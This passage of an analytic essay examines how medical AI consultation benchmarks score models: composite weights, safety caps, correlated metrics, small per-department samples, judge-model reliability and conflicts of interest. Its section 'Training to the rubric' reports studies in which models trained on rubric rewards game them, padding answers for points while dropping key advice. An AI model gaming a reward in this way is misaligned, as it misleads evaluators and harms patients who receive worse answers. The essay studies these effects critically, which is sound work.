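The weights keep a refusing system from ranking near the top, but it wouldn't rank last. It gets 0.11 for asking no unnecessary questions, 0.10 across the two drug metrics for prescribing no drugs, and about 0.04 from its plan safety score of 0.95. Its total is about 0.25 even if it gets nothing for the other eight metrics. The same formula gives about 0.05 to Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 to LongCat-Flash-Chat, which both try to help the patient. If the refusing system also got the perfect question-order score that the paper's definition implies, its total would rise to about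 0.36.

The appendix also describes a safety cap, which limits a model's total to 0.45 if the model proposes even one treatment with a serious violation, such as a major drug interaction. The cap is meant to stop an unsafe model from making up for its errors with high scores on other metrics. All 19 models had some severe drug interactions, so the cap should apply to all of them, but 13 of the published totals are above 0.45, including Gemini-3-Pro's 0.808.

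Applying the cap would create a different problem, because those 13 models would all tie at 0.45. If one error anywhere triggers the cap, a model's score also depends on the size of the test. A model that makes a serious error in one plan out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of avoiding the cap in a test of 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance in a test of 5,000. The larger test therefore makes the same model look much worse, even though it provides better evidence.

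The published totals differ from the appendix in another way. GPT-5.1 at its medium setting has the middle score on all 12 metrics, so its total before the cap should be 0.50, but the table gives 0.555. The gaps between the top three models match the formula, so this discrepancy doesn't affect their order.

### How many abilities do twelve metrics capture?

If two metrics always rank models in the same order, the second adds little to the ranking. A rank correlation measures this agreement, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

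The 12 primary metrics in MedConsultBench rank all 19 models in nearly the same order, as they do the ten non-reasoning models alone. With every metric scored so that higher is better, the rank correlations for all 66 pairs of metrics are between about 0.98 and 1.00. The lowest is between completeness and the metric for drugs that conflict with the patient's condition.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, offer a way to express this kind of overlap as a single number. Their "effective dimensionality" is

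ED = 1 / Σλ²

where each λ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along one independent direction. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, ED is 4. If one accounts for nearly everything, ED is close to 1. Sha and Zhao applied it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked general-purpose models on six tests. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an ED of only 1.7. A similar calculation on the ranks in MedConsultBench gives less than 1.1 for its 12 metrics.

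The 19 models range from a small Llama model to Gemini-3-Pro, and the larger and newer ones are better at nearly everything. That alone can produce high correlations between metrics such as history taking and drug safety, even if they measure different abilities. Similarly, reading skill and running speed rise together among children aged 4 to 16 because both improve with age, but among ten-year-olds the two may have little to do with each other.

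Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models. In a selected group of 188 well-known models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

High correlations can also come from a "halo", where a grader's overall impression of an answer influences every score. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, cautions that correlated scores aren't by themselves evidence of a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Many of MedConsultBench's metrics also come from fixed rules instead of a judge, so a halo could explain only part of the pattern.

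Results for the strongest models in MedConsultBench suggest that history-taking may be a separate ability from diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-5.1 (high) on four of the five history metrics, but GPT-5.1 wins on the fifth and on all seven metrics for the later stages. The margins are tiny, so this pattern needs testing on more cases. Such a difference matters to a hospital choosing between two good systems, but comparing models of widely varying quality can hide it.

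Correlations this high are odd even if general ability explains most of the results. A pass rate of 85% on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and many neighbouring models in the table differ by only one point. Testing all the models on the same cases removes some of this noise, but one would still expect chance to swap the order of more models. With results for individual cases, one could find out why it didn't.

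### Chance findings among many metrics

The more metrics a benchmark has, the more likely it is that one of them will show a difference by luck. Researchers often call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If two equally good systems take 22 independent tests at this level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²² = 68%

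Comparing many models makes this worse. Nineteen models form 171 pairs, and comparing every pair on 12 metrics takes 2,052 tests. If there were no real differences, about 100 of these tests would still come out significant. The tests overlap, so the false findings would tend to cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns about the same problem and recommends analysing all the models in one statistical model.

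A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied this to 40 comparisons between models on a leaderboard. Each comparison then needed about 2.1 times as many test questions to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. No gap of 2 percentage points or less could be distinguished from chance, but 16 of the 17 gaps between 5 and 15 points still could.

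With 12 metrics and 19 models, some model will nearly always be slightly ahead on something, which weakens the claim that MedConsultBench reveals each model's clinical "style". DeepSeek-R1, for example, leads Gemini-3-Pro on completeness by only 0.81 to 0.80. A hospital that cares most about drug interactions can reduce this problem by choosing that metric before it sees the results.

### Training to the rubric

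A total also becomes less reliable when developers train models to raise it. They can do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well. In medicine, the score can come from a judge model that applies a rubric.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on more than 12,000 medical prompts. In the run with the more accurate grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 32%, which looks like a large improvement.

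Three stronger judge models then compared its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for conciseness. Its answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

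The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, at 76% and 23%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation between length and the criteria that reward content, but they didn't prove that these criteria caused the decline. The judges without rubrics also had instructions to rate conciseness and look for false claims, so they may have been especially hard on long answers.

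*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment that examined the cause more closely. After training on summed criteria, the small model Qwen3-4B met more criteria of the kind it had trained on, and its coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written and the team had kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the specific patient and states it clearly.

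In one prompt, the user said only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion required the reply not to bury the advice to seek care under a mass of other text.

The team also edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what the summed score rewarded:

| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
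|---|---|
| Name another relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so the last two changes are no larger than noise. If these results apply to the man with chest pain, an answer that left out the instruction to call an ambulance but named one more disease could score higher than the original.

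The researchers then tried making the answers 42% shorter, which hardly helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. They also grouped the same criteria and gave an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's points for serious failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 and had better coverage.

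This supports using gates, but it doesn't show that they have to be all-or-nothing. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well, at 36.3. Both seem to work because a model can no longer earn points for each easy criterion separately. None of these versions reached the original model's 54.1, although some of that score came from cautious answers that missed most of the other requirements.

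Penalizing wrong content may also help. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), models trained on yes/no criteria earned higher training scores than a model that also lost points for incorrect statements. But with the same criteria, the model with penalties averaged 51.5 on medical tests, against 49.3 without them, and gave shorter answers.

These experiments show that a higher HealthBench score can come with worse answers, so a company that trains its system on the same kind of criteria should expect people to ask for other evidence. They don't show that the leading consultation systems have learned to exploit rubrics. The experiments used single answers, language models did most of the grading, and the first two experiments trained mainly small models.

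### Ways to make a total more trustworthy

The simplest protection is to publish the separate results next to the total. In the invented example, anyone who sees that A scored 0.50 on diagnosis can decide whether its good communication makes up for that. A hospital can also apply its own weights to the results for each stage. A clinic that uses a system only to take histories before a doctor's visit may reasonably choose A.

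Benchmark makers can also test whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the total. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, averages nine metrics, six of which are scored by judge models and make up 67% of the total. *FinTrace* removed each metric in turn and ranked the 13 models again. The top three never changed, and the largest reported change was equivalent to reversing the order of one of the 78 possible pairs of models.

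Other rankings are less stable. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model changed in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. The leader with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

MedConsultBench's published scores allow a rough version of this check. If one stage's weight is raised, the others are reduced in proportion, and the safety cap is left out, Gemini-3-Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.1 (high) until treatment makes up about 74% of the total, compared with 15% in the benchmark. GPT-5.1 stays ahead of DeepSeek-R1 until history makes up about 72%, compared with 55% in the benchmark. The order of these three models therefore depends little on the chosen weights, though the smaller gaps could still be due to chance.

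Gates work best for a few failures that nothing else can make up for, such as missing an emergency or ignoring a severe allergy. They are also fairer when they apply to each case separately. In *GAPS* (2025), an answer with a critical error scores zero for that case, however good the rest is. A model that makes such errors in 1% of cases loses at most about one point from its average, and a larger test doesn't make it look worse. But a one-point loss is easy to overlook, so the results should also include the number of critical errors.

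A gate also can't catch an error that the grader misses. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) discusses an AI system that assesses patients before an anaesthetic. Its score is capped if it misses a critical risk, such as past treatment with the cancer drug bleomycin. If the judge model also misses the bleomycin treatment, the cap isn't applied and the score stays high.

Benchmark makers can find such weaknesses before publication, with little effort, by testing deliberately bad systems. Qiao and colleagues' refusing system exposed the fault in their safety metric. Others could add a system that diagnoses after a single question and one that lists as many diseases as it can. They could also take a good answer to the chest-pain case and delete the sentence about the ambulance. If the total barely falls, the benchmark needs fixing before anyone uses it to choose a system.

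## Whether scores can be compared between departments

A hospital that wants to use a consultation system in cardiology needs to know how well it works there, and a total score across all departments doesn't show this. CSEDB and similar benchmarks therefore report a score for each department. In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, the journal version of the CSEDB study, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) also use these scores to suggest where hospitals can rely on language models. They write that imaging, laboratory and pharmacy departments can safely adopt "semi-automated use", such as standardising the terms in reports, while oncology and neurosurgery need human supervision.

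The advice may be sensible, but standardising terms isn't one of CSEDB's 30 metrics. The dataset also contains no images, so the imaging department's score comes from written questions alone. A more basic problem is that each department has few questions.

### Under three questions per cell

CSEDB's 26 departments and 30 metrics make a grid of 780 cells. With 2,069 questions, that is an average of 2.7 per cell.

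If the questions were spread evenly, each department would have about 80. When a system passes a share p of n questions, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate of 60% on 80 questions, the margin is about 11 points either way. Wang and colleagues give the actual number of questions for four departments, all of them below the average:

| Department | Questions | Margin at a 60% pass rate |
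|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 70 | 11.5 points |
| Imaging | 68 | 11.6 points |
| Thyroid and breast surgery | 65 | 11.9 points |
| Dentistry | 56 | 12.8 points |

These margins are for pass/fail questions with equal weights. Partial credit usually makes them smaller, while risk weights make them larger because a few heavily weighted questions have so much influence on the score. Wang and colleagues ran every model three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but adds no new cases.

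A comparison between two departments is even less certain, because both scores have a margin of error. With 80 questions in each department, the gap has to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. If a system were equally good in all 26 departments, about 16 of the 325 possible pairs would still differ significantly by chance, and its best department would typically score about 22 points higher than its worst. Dividing the significance threshold by 325 to correct for this raises the required gap to about 29 points. Wang and colleagues corrected for the 15 possible pairs of models, but that correction doesn't account for the number of department pairs.

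Scores on smaller groups of questions are even less reliable. The paper mentions cardiology's safety score on questions with the highest risk weight as an example of a useful breakdown. Nine metrics have that weight, so if the questions were spread evenly, cardiology would have about 24 questions with that weight, and the score would have a margin of error of about 20 points. A chart in the preprint by Wang and colleagues splits each department's questions by the five risk weights, and some of the cells have no questions.

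A perfect score isn't strong evidence of safety either. A system that fails 63% of questions about severe allergies would still answer all three of cardiology's correctly about one time in twenty. Even 80 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

MedGPT scored a perfect 1.00 on high-risk medication for children. All six models' scores on that metric are multiples of 1/15 (0.93, for example, is 14/15), which suggests that the metric has only 15 questions, or five that each model answered three times. Fifteen perfect answers are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

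### Why a lower score need not mean lower ability

More questions would narrow the margins of error, but they wouldn't make scores comparable between departments, because each department has its own questions and some sets are harder than others.

ClinConsensus shows how much case difficulty can affect a department's scores. Zheng and colleagues labelled its cases as low, medium or high difficulty, and the 11 models averaged CACS@10 scores of 28.5%, 24.8% and 18.0% at these levels. About 68% of the neurology and psychiatry cases were high difficulty, compared with 32% of all cases. That mix alone predicts an average score of about 21% for these specialties. The models did about that well or slightly better, since their average was at least 21.3% in every group of specialties. GPT-5.2 scored 28.4% in neurology and psychiatry and 35.4% in its best group, but this gap may be due more to the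 difficulty of the cases than to the model's ability.

How researchers select cases can also distort the comparison. Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which the combined score of three earlier models was above 50%. If models handle nine out of ten dermatology cases well, such a filter removes those nine, and the published dermatology score covers only the tenth.

Departments can also differ in how strictly they score an answer and, in CSEDB, in which metrics their specialists kept. For example, a clinical laboratory has little use for metrics about prescribing. If its specialist dropped the nine metrics that concern drugs, o3's score would rise from about 71% to 74% without any change in its answers. This estimate assumes that every metric has the same number of questions and that o3 scores its published average on each one.

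Different rules for matching a diagnosis also make scores hard to compare. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested models on two sets of acute-care cases and on a third set from nine groups of specialties. The third set gives credit for acceptable alternative diagnoses, so the paper warns that accuracy on that set isn't directly comparable with accuracy on the other two.

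Some departments also depend more on information that a conversation can't provide. In *CP-Env*, every model chose departments with over 90% precision. The models found the diagnosis most reliably in specialties with distinctive symptoms, less reliably in internal medicine, and least reliably in departments that depend heavily on objective examinations. The paper attributes some of the low scores to poor questioning, but a skilled doctor who could only exchange messages with the patient might struggle in the same departments.

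Several departments treat the same diseases. A man with chest pain could belong to cardiology or emergency medicine, or to gastroenterology if he turns out to have heartburn. If researchers sort cases by final diagnosis, the heartburn cases go to gastroenterology, and the cardiology score doesn't measure how often a system mistakes heartburn for a heart attack.

ClinConsensus lets a case have several specialty labels, but Zheng and colleagues used only the first when they compared groups. One case, about a patient whose cancer immunotherapy may have caused lung inflammation, concerns both respiratory medicine and oncology. Every model met fewer than 10 of the case's 30 criteria. Whether the case lowers the respiratory score or the oncology score may depend on which label came first.

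### How the case mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose two invented systems each complete 80 cardiology cases, but A gets mostly hard ones and B mostly easy ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Hard cases | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **All cases** | **48 of 80 (60%)** | **59 of 80 (74%)** |

System A is better on both kinds of case but scores 14 points lower overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. The same can happen with one system in two departments. If the first column were the system's cardiology results and the second its dermatology results, the system would be better in cardiology at each level of difficulty but score lower there overall.

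CSEDB avoids this problem when it compares models within one department, because all six models answered the same questions. Scores need more careful comparison when a benchmark changes its questions. MedBench v4 uses a new selection about every three months so that developers can't train on a fixed test. Each selection samples from every task and specialty, which keeps small specialties in the test, but the cases within a specialty could still be harder in one quarter than in the next.

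One remedy is to calculate both scores for the same mix of easy and hard cases. If half the cases are easy, A scores 70% and B scores 62.5%. If nine out of ten are easy, A scores 86% and B scores 80.5%. A hospital should use the mix it expects among its own patients.

A hospital may not want to remove the effect of case difficulty from its scores completely. If neurology patients are harder to diagnose, the system will make more mistakes with them, whatever its underlying ability. An unadjusted score can help predict those mistakes, but only if the test cases resemble the hospital's patients.

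### Which model leads in which department

Wang and colleagues found that no model led in every department. MedGPT had high safety scores in most of them, especially obstetrics, psychiatry and paediatrics. DeepSeek-R1 was less safe in obstetrics and psychiatry but fairly competitive in thyroid and breast surgery and in surgery of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. o3 did poorly on effectiveness in infectious diseases. They conclude that hospitals should choose a model to suit the setting.

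The models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain these results, but chance might explain some of them. MedGPT's average lead over DeepSeek-R1 on effectiveness was about 7 points in the preprint. If the questions were spread evenly, each of the 26 departments would have only about 35 on effectiveness. Even if MedGPT were 7 points better in every department, DeepSeek-R1 could easily score higher in one or two by chance.

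Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, found a similar pattern when they tested 71 models on exam questions from 11 medical topics. GPT-5 led in eight topics, while Gemini-2.5-Pro led in two, one of which covered muscles, bones and skin. Kimi-K2, which ranked 12th overall, was well ahead of GPT-5 on communication, although that result is based on only 31 questions.

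*Beyond the Individual* (2026) found a more consistent leader in Aegle, a system in which several simulated specialists work from a shared patient record. The study compared the quality of Aegle's notes with that of notes from other multi-agent systems across the 24 departments of ClinicalBench, and found no department where Aegle's were consistently worse. This result does not cover diagnosis.

Even one department can be too broad for a single score. In respiratory medicine, *RESPClinBench* (2026) tested seven models on 196 cases about lung nodules (small growths visible on a scan) and 427 about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term disease that restricts breathing. Qwen3.6-27B came first on COPD but third on nodules. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.64, which isn't statistically significant with only seven models, so the study can't establish how closely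 the two abilities are related. A hospital that wants help with lung nodules should therefore look at the nodule score instead of the overall respiratory score.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Item response theory is a way to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to grading by language models:

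P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1. If these were the typical difficulties in two departments, the system's scores would differ by 23 points even though its ability was the same in both.

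Luo and colleagues use a version that adds each question's discrimination, a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The same system has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 if a is 2, and a 62% chance if a is 0.5. A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers.

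The theory assumes that the questions on a topic measure one main ability. Luo and colleagues started with 100 questions per topic and removed those that were only weakly related to the rest. This left 31 questions on communication and 55 to 69 on most other topics. A cardiology score that mixes anatomy, drug knowledge and reading ECGs could also fail to measure one main ability.

To test their method, the team used the answers of 57 models to estimate the properties of the questions. They then estimated the abilities of the remaining models from 80% of the questions and predicted their answers to the other 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time. It's hard to judge this result because the paper doesn't compare it with a simple rule, such as predicting that a model will get a question right if most others did.

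The team also compared its rankings with those from six outside benchmarks. Its rankings agreed with four of the benchmarks slightly better than rankings by plain accuracy did, and with the other two equally well, but no individual difference was statistically significant.

A larger problem is that the formula depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in a department leaves all the predictions the same, so results from that department alone can't show whether the models are weak or the questions are hard.

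Luo and colleagues describe communication as a weakness of most models because the top 15 had an average ability of only 0.89 on that topic. But they fitted each topic separately, on a scale where the average of all the models is 0. The low figure therefore means that the top 15 were less far ahead of the other models in communication than in other topics, not that they were worse at communication than at cardiology. The communication topic also had only 31 questions, which could have made the top models' lead look smaller.

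Anchor cases, which appear in more than one test, can help connect the scales. For example, a benchmark could include the man with chest pain in cardiology, emergency medicine and gastroenterology, and specialists from all three could grade the same answers. If the gastroenterologists consistently gave 10 points less than the cardiologists, part of the gap between those departments would come from stricter grading. Anchors work less well for departments that have little in common, such as dentistry and psychiatry.

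Item response theory also needs results from many test-takers. CSEDB tested only six models, so the number that passed a yes/no question is a very rough measure of its difficulty. Exam makers usually try out new questions on people first, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) explains, and attempts to predict difficulty from the text alone have had limited success. Even with 71 models, Luo and colleagues couldn't get stable results when fitting all 11 topics together.

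### Better estimates for small departments

The most direct remedy is to set a minimum number of cases per department. A margin of error of 5 points at a 60% pass rate requires about 370 cases per department, or roughly 9,600 for 26 departments. ClinConsensus needed 8 to 16 hours per case, so doctors would need at least 77,000 hours to write that many.

The planned second version of CSEDB, with more than 25,000 cases, would have about 960 per department, giving each department's score a margin of error of about 3 points. But each of the 780 combinations of department and metric would have only about 32 cases, with a margin of 17 points. The second version's new metrics for individual departments should make each score more relevant to that department's work but harder to compare with other departments' scores.

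Another option is to combine departments. Zheng and colleagues merged 36 specialties into eight groups, with 226 to 472 cases in each, to avoid estimates based on very few cases. But combined scores are less specific, so a hospital that wants a system for psychiatry gets a score that also includes neurology.

The number of questions can also overstate the evidence. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for a cancer of the upper throat, has 103 consultation questions from 42 cases. A model that misreads one case may get several questions wrong, so the 103 questions provide less evidence than 103 separate cases would. The groups of questions range in size from two on diagnostic tests to 43 on treatment, and according to the paper, their scores aren't equally precise.

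Partial pooling makes better use of small samples by moving each department's score towards the overall average, with the largest adjustments where there is least evidence:

adjusted score = w × department score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = T / (T + S)

T is the variance of the true scores between departments, and S is the variance from having a limited number of cases. Suppose a system averages 60% overall but 45% on dentistry's 56 questions, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then w is about 0.37, and the adjusted dentistry score is about 54%. With 500 questions, w would be about 0.84 and the adjusted score about 47%.

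This usually gives more accurate estimates, but it can make a truly dangerous department look closer to normal, so reports should also show the original score. Both scores need an interval so that readers don't mistake the gap between 54% and 57% for a meaningful difference. RESPClinBench reports intervals for its overall scores, such as 70.5 to 72.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, and the comparison of Aegle's notes reports them for every department.

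### What a coarse grid can still find

Benchmark developers can reply that an overall average hides problems that even a rough breakdown reveals. Zheng and colleagues make this argument for ClinConsensus, where models with similar totals had different weaknesses. Although 80 questions are too few to rank departments, they can still expose a large gap. Even after a correction for 26 comparisons, a department scoring about 17 points below a well-established overall average would stand out.

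Rejecting a system also takes much less evidence than approving it. If a system fails all three allergy questions in cardiology, its true failure rate on them is probably above 37%, which is reason enough to keep it away from patients there until someone investigates. If it passes all three, the rate could still be as high as 63%.

A grid like CSEDB's is therefore useful as a first screen. DeepSeek-R1's lower safety scores in obstetrics and psychiatry are a good reason to test it further in those departments. The second test needs new cases, because the lowest of 26 scores is likely to be low partly through bad luck. It should also include any high-scoring departments where the hospital plans to use the system, since good luck can also hide a weakness.

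## Whether the graders and their standards can be trusted

All the scores described so far depend on a grader marking the answers. Doctors did this in a few studies, but most benchmarks use a judge model, because doctors can't mark every answer each time a new system comes out. CSEDB alone needed more than 37,000 gradings, because six models each answered 2,069 questions three times.

### How a judge model marks an answer

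CSEDB's judge receives the patient's case, the system's answer, a reference answer and the scoring rules. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues also give the judge a role and a fixed order of steps, and tell it to check its marks before submitting them. The judge returns one mark for a yes/no metric, or one mark per rule if the metric allows partial credit.

Most of the difficulty in grading comes from wording. Suppose a criterion for the man with chest pain is "tells the patient to call an ambulance now", and a system writes, "If the pain hasn't gone in ten minutes, call an ambulance." A strict grader would mark the criterion as not met because the man has already waited forty minutes, while a lenient one might accept the answer because it mentions an ambulance. Two cardiologists could disagree in the same way, so benchmark makers need to measure how much graders agree.

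### High agreement that means little

Suppose a doctor and a judge model mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor: met** | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| **Doctor: not met** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the doctor agree on 88 of the 100, but the judge caught only two of the ten failures the doctor found. A judge that marked everything as met would agree with the doctor on 90.

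Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each marked at random but kept their own share of "met" marks. If they mark 90% and 94% of items "met", chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. If they actually agree on 88% of items, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.19. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders. For marks on a scale, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

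Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so rare failures count as much as common passes. In the example, the two scores are 0.93 and 0.25, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.59. Random guessing at the right overall rate scores about 0.5 on macro-F1 and 0 on kappa.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, saw the same effect when they trained a judge model on doctors' scores. When they left out a step that balanced common and rare scores in the training data, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because it gave the most common scores more often. Raw agreement isn't always misleading, though. The judge in *MLB* (2026), a benchmark that 300 physicians helped to build, had an accuracy of 92.1% and a kappa of 0.81.

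### CSEDB's check of its judge

Wang and colleagues asked four oncologists to decide independently whether models' answers met 411 oncology criteria. The oncologists agreed with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.625. DeepSeek-R1, the judge model, scored 0.601 against them, higher than one of the four oncologists. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent as an average physician.

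The comparison is fair, but both figures are low. If guessing scores 0.5, the doctors were only a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the judge was a fifth of the way.

The paper also reports kappas of 0.45 among the doctors and 0.42 between the judge and the doctors, both from independent blinded ratings. Both are higher than the macro-F1 scores would suggest. When two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, kappa equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1, so a macro-F1 of 0.601 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.20. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Before the main test, the team revised the judge's prompt and rules until kappa reached at least 0.40 on a calibration sample. The 95% interval around the later 0.42 runs from 0.28 to 0.55, so the true value could be below 0.40.

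None of this tests the judge in the other 25 departments, most of which relied on a single specialist for their standards. The judge might do better on children's drug doses, where it can compare numbers, and worse in psychiatry, where a criterion may depend on how the system phrased a question about suicide. Wang and colleagues call the oncology figure conservative because the field is complex. That is plausible, but without checks in other departments, anyone comparing obstetrics with paediatrics has to assume the judge is equally strict in both.

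A judge's errors can also make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose it passes 95% of safe answers and half of unsafe ones. A system that is safe 90% of the time scores 90.5%, and one that is safe 70% of the time scores 81.5%. The systems are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 9, and the weaker system looks much safer than it is.

### A judge and a winner with something at stake

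DeepSeek-R1 was both a grader and one of the six models tested. To check whether it favoured itself, Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-4.1, GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 ranked the six models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1, and GLM-4.6's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with DeepSeek-R1's, equivalent to swapping one neighbouring pair. Favouritism therefore probably didn't decide the ranking, although a preference worth a few points could go unnoticed because the models' scores were so far apart.

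The scores themselves were less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other judges' scores differed from DeepSeek-R1's by an average of 0.23 to 0.25. This is larger than the winner's lead, although Wang and colleagues call it small. If the figures refer to individual questions, as their narrow intervals suggest, DeepSeek-R1 and another judge would give opposite verdicts on roughly a quarter of yes/no answers. Many of these disagreements would cancel out over 2,069 questions, but fewer would in a department with 80.

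Other studies of favouritism have mixed results. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5. In *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests whether models revise a diagnosis as evidence arrives, GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its agreement with doctors was 78.9% on its own answers and 81.0% on the other models'. But *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which looked for judges that favour themselves or related models, found evaluator bias and recommends that physicians check the results. Using a judge from a company with no model in the test would avoid the most obvious problem.

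MedGPT, which came first or tied for first on 29 of the 30 metrics, belongs to the company that led the study. Nine of the authors worked for Medlinker, including all four who drafted the paper, according to the conflict-of-interest statement in the preprint by Wang and colleagues. Future Doctor, which describes MedGPT as its own model, announced in a February 2026 press release that the model had scored highest "across all key categories".

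Even if the company tested its own product honestly, the people who built MedGPT also helped decide what a safe answer looks like, so the model and the benchmark may share the same assumptions. On an outside test, HealthBench Consensus, which is part of HealthBench, MedGPT scored 0.902 and DeepSeek-R1 0.893, a lead of about one point compared with about 15 on CSEDB. Wang and colleagues see this as confirming their ranking. It could also mean that most of the lead on CSEDB depends on Medlinker's own questions, although scores near 0.9 leave little room for a large gap. An independent team could settle this by testing the same models on new questions from specialists with no connection to the company.

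### Claude's near-zero scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.00 and 0.37 on all 30 CSEDB metrics, far below the other five models:

| Metric | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lowest of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing common diseases | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Recognising life-threatening symptoms | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Avoiding lethal drug interactions | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| High-risk medication for children | 0.00 | 0.53 |
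| Avoiding errors in critical clinical data | 0.37 | 0.67 |

A leading general-purpose model from 2025 can probably diagnose more than one common disease in ten, since GPT-4, a much older model, was right in more than half of ClinicalBench's hospital cases. If a result is as low as one in ten, evaluators should check the testing software before drawing conclusions about the model.

Many of Claude's answers may have arrived empty, cut off or in the wrong format. A truncated answer would fail most yes/no metrics but could still earn partial credit on the others. Claude's averages fit this explanation, at 0.10 on the yes/no metrics and 0.29 on the others, but a model that was bad at medicine could show the same pattern.

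Neither version of the study explains these scores in its main text. Using a different judge wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, since any competent judge would fail a blank answer. Someone with access to the raw answers could probably find the cause by reading thirty of them. The cause matters for the overall results as well as Claude's reputation, because excluding Claude would raise the average total score from 57% to about 66%.

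### Doctors who disagree

Doctors also disagree with one another, so having them mark everything wouldn't solve the problem. In July 2026, *Beijing Daily* reported on a test that Beijing Friendship Hospital ran with several other hospitals. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and o1) gave opinions on real cases from seven departments, including cardiology and oncology. More than 400 practising doctors graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings differed by seniority and region. AI graders also marked the answers, and they ranked a different model first than the doctors did.

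Li Jian, an interventional radiologist on the team, blames the split on AI graders that accept only the standard answer. Li gives the example of chest pain. A cardiologist would first investigate coronary heart disease, a respiratory doctor would think of a blood clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor would immediately do an ECG to rule out a heart attack. Each approach is reasonable within its specialty, but a grader with one reference answer may reward only one of them.

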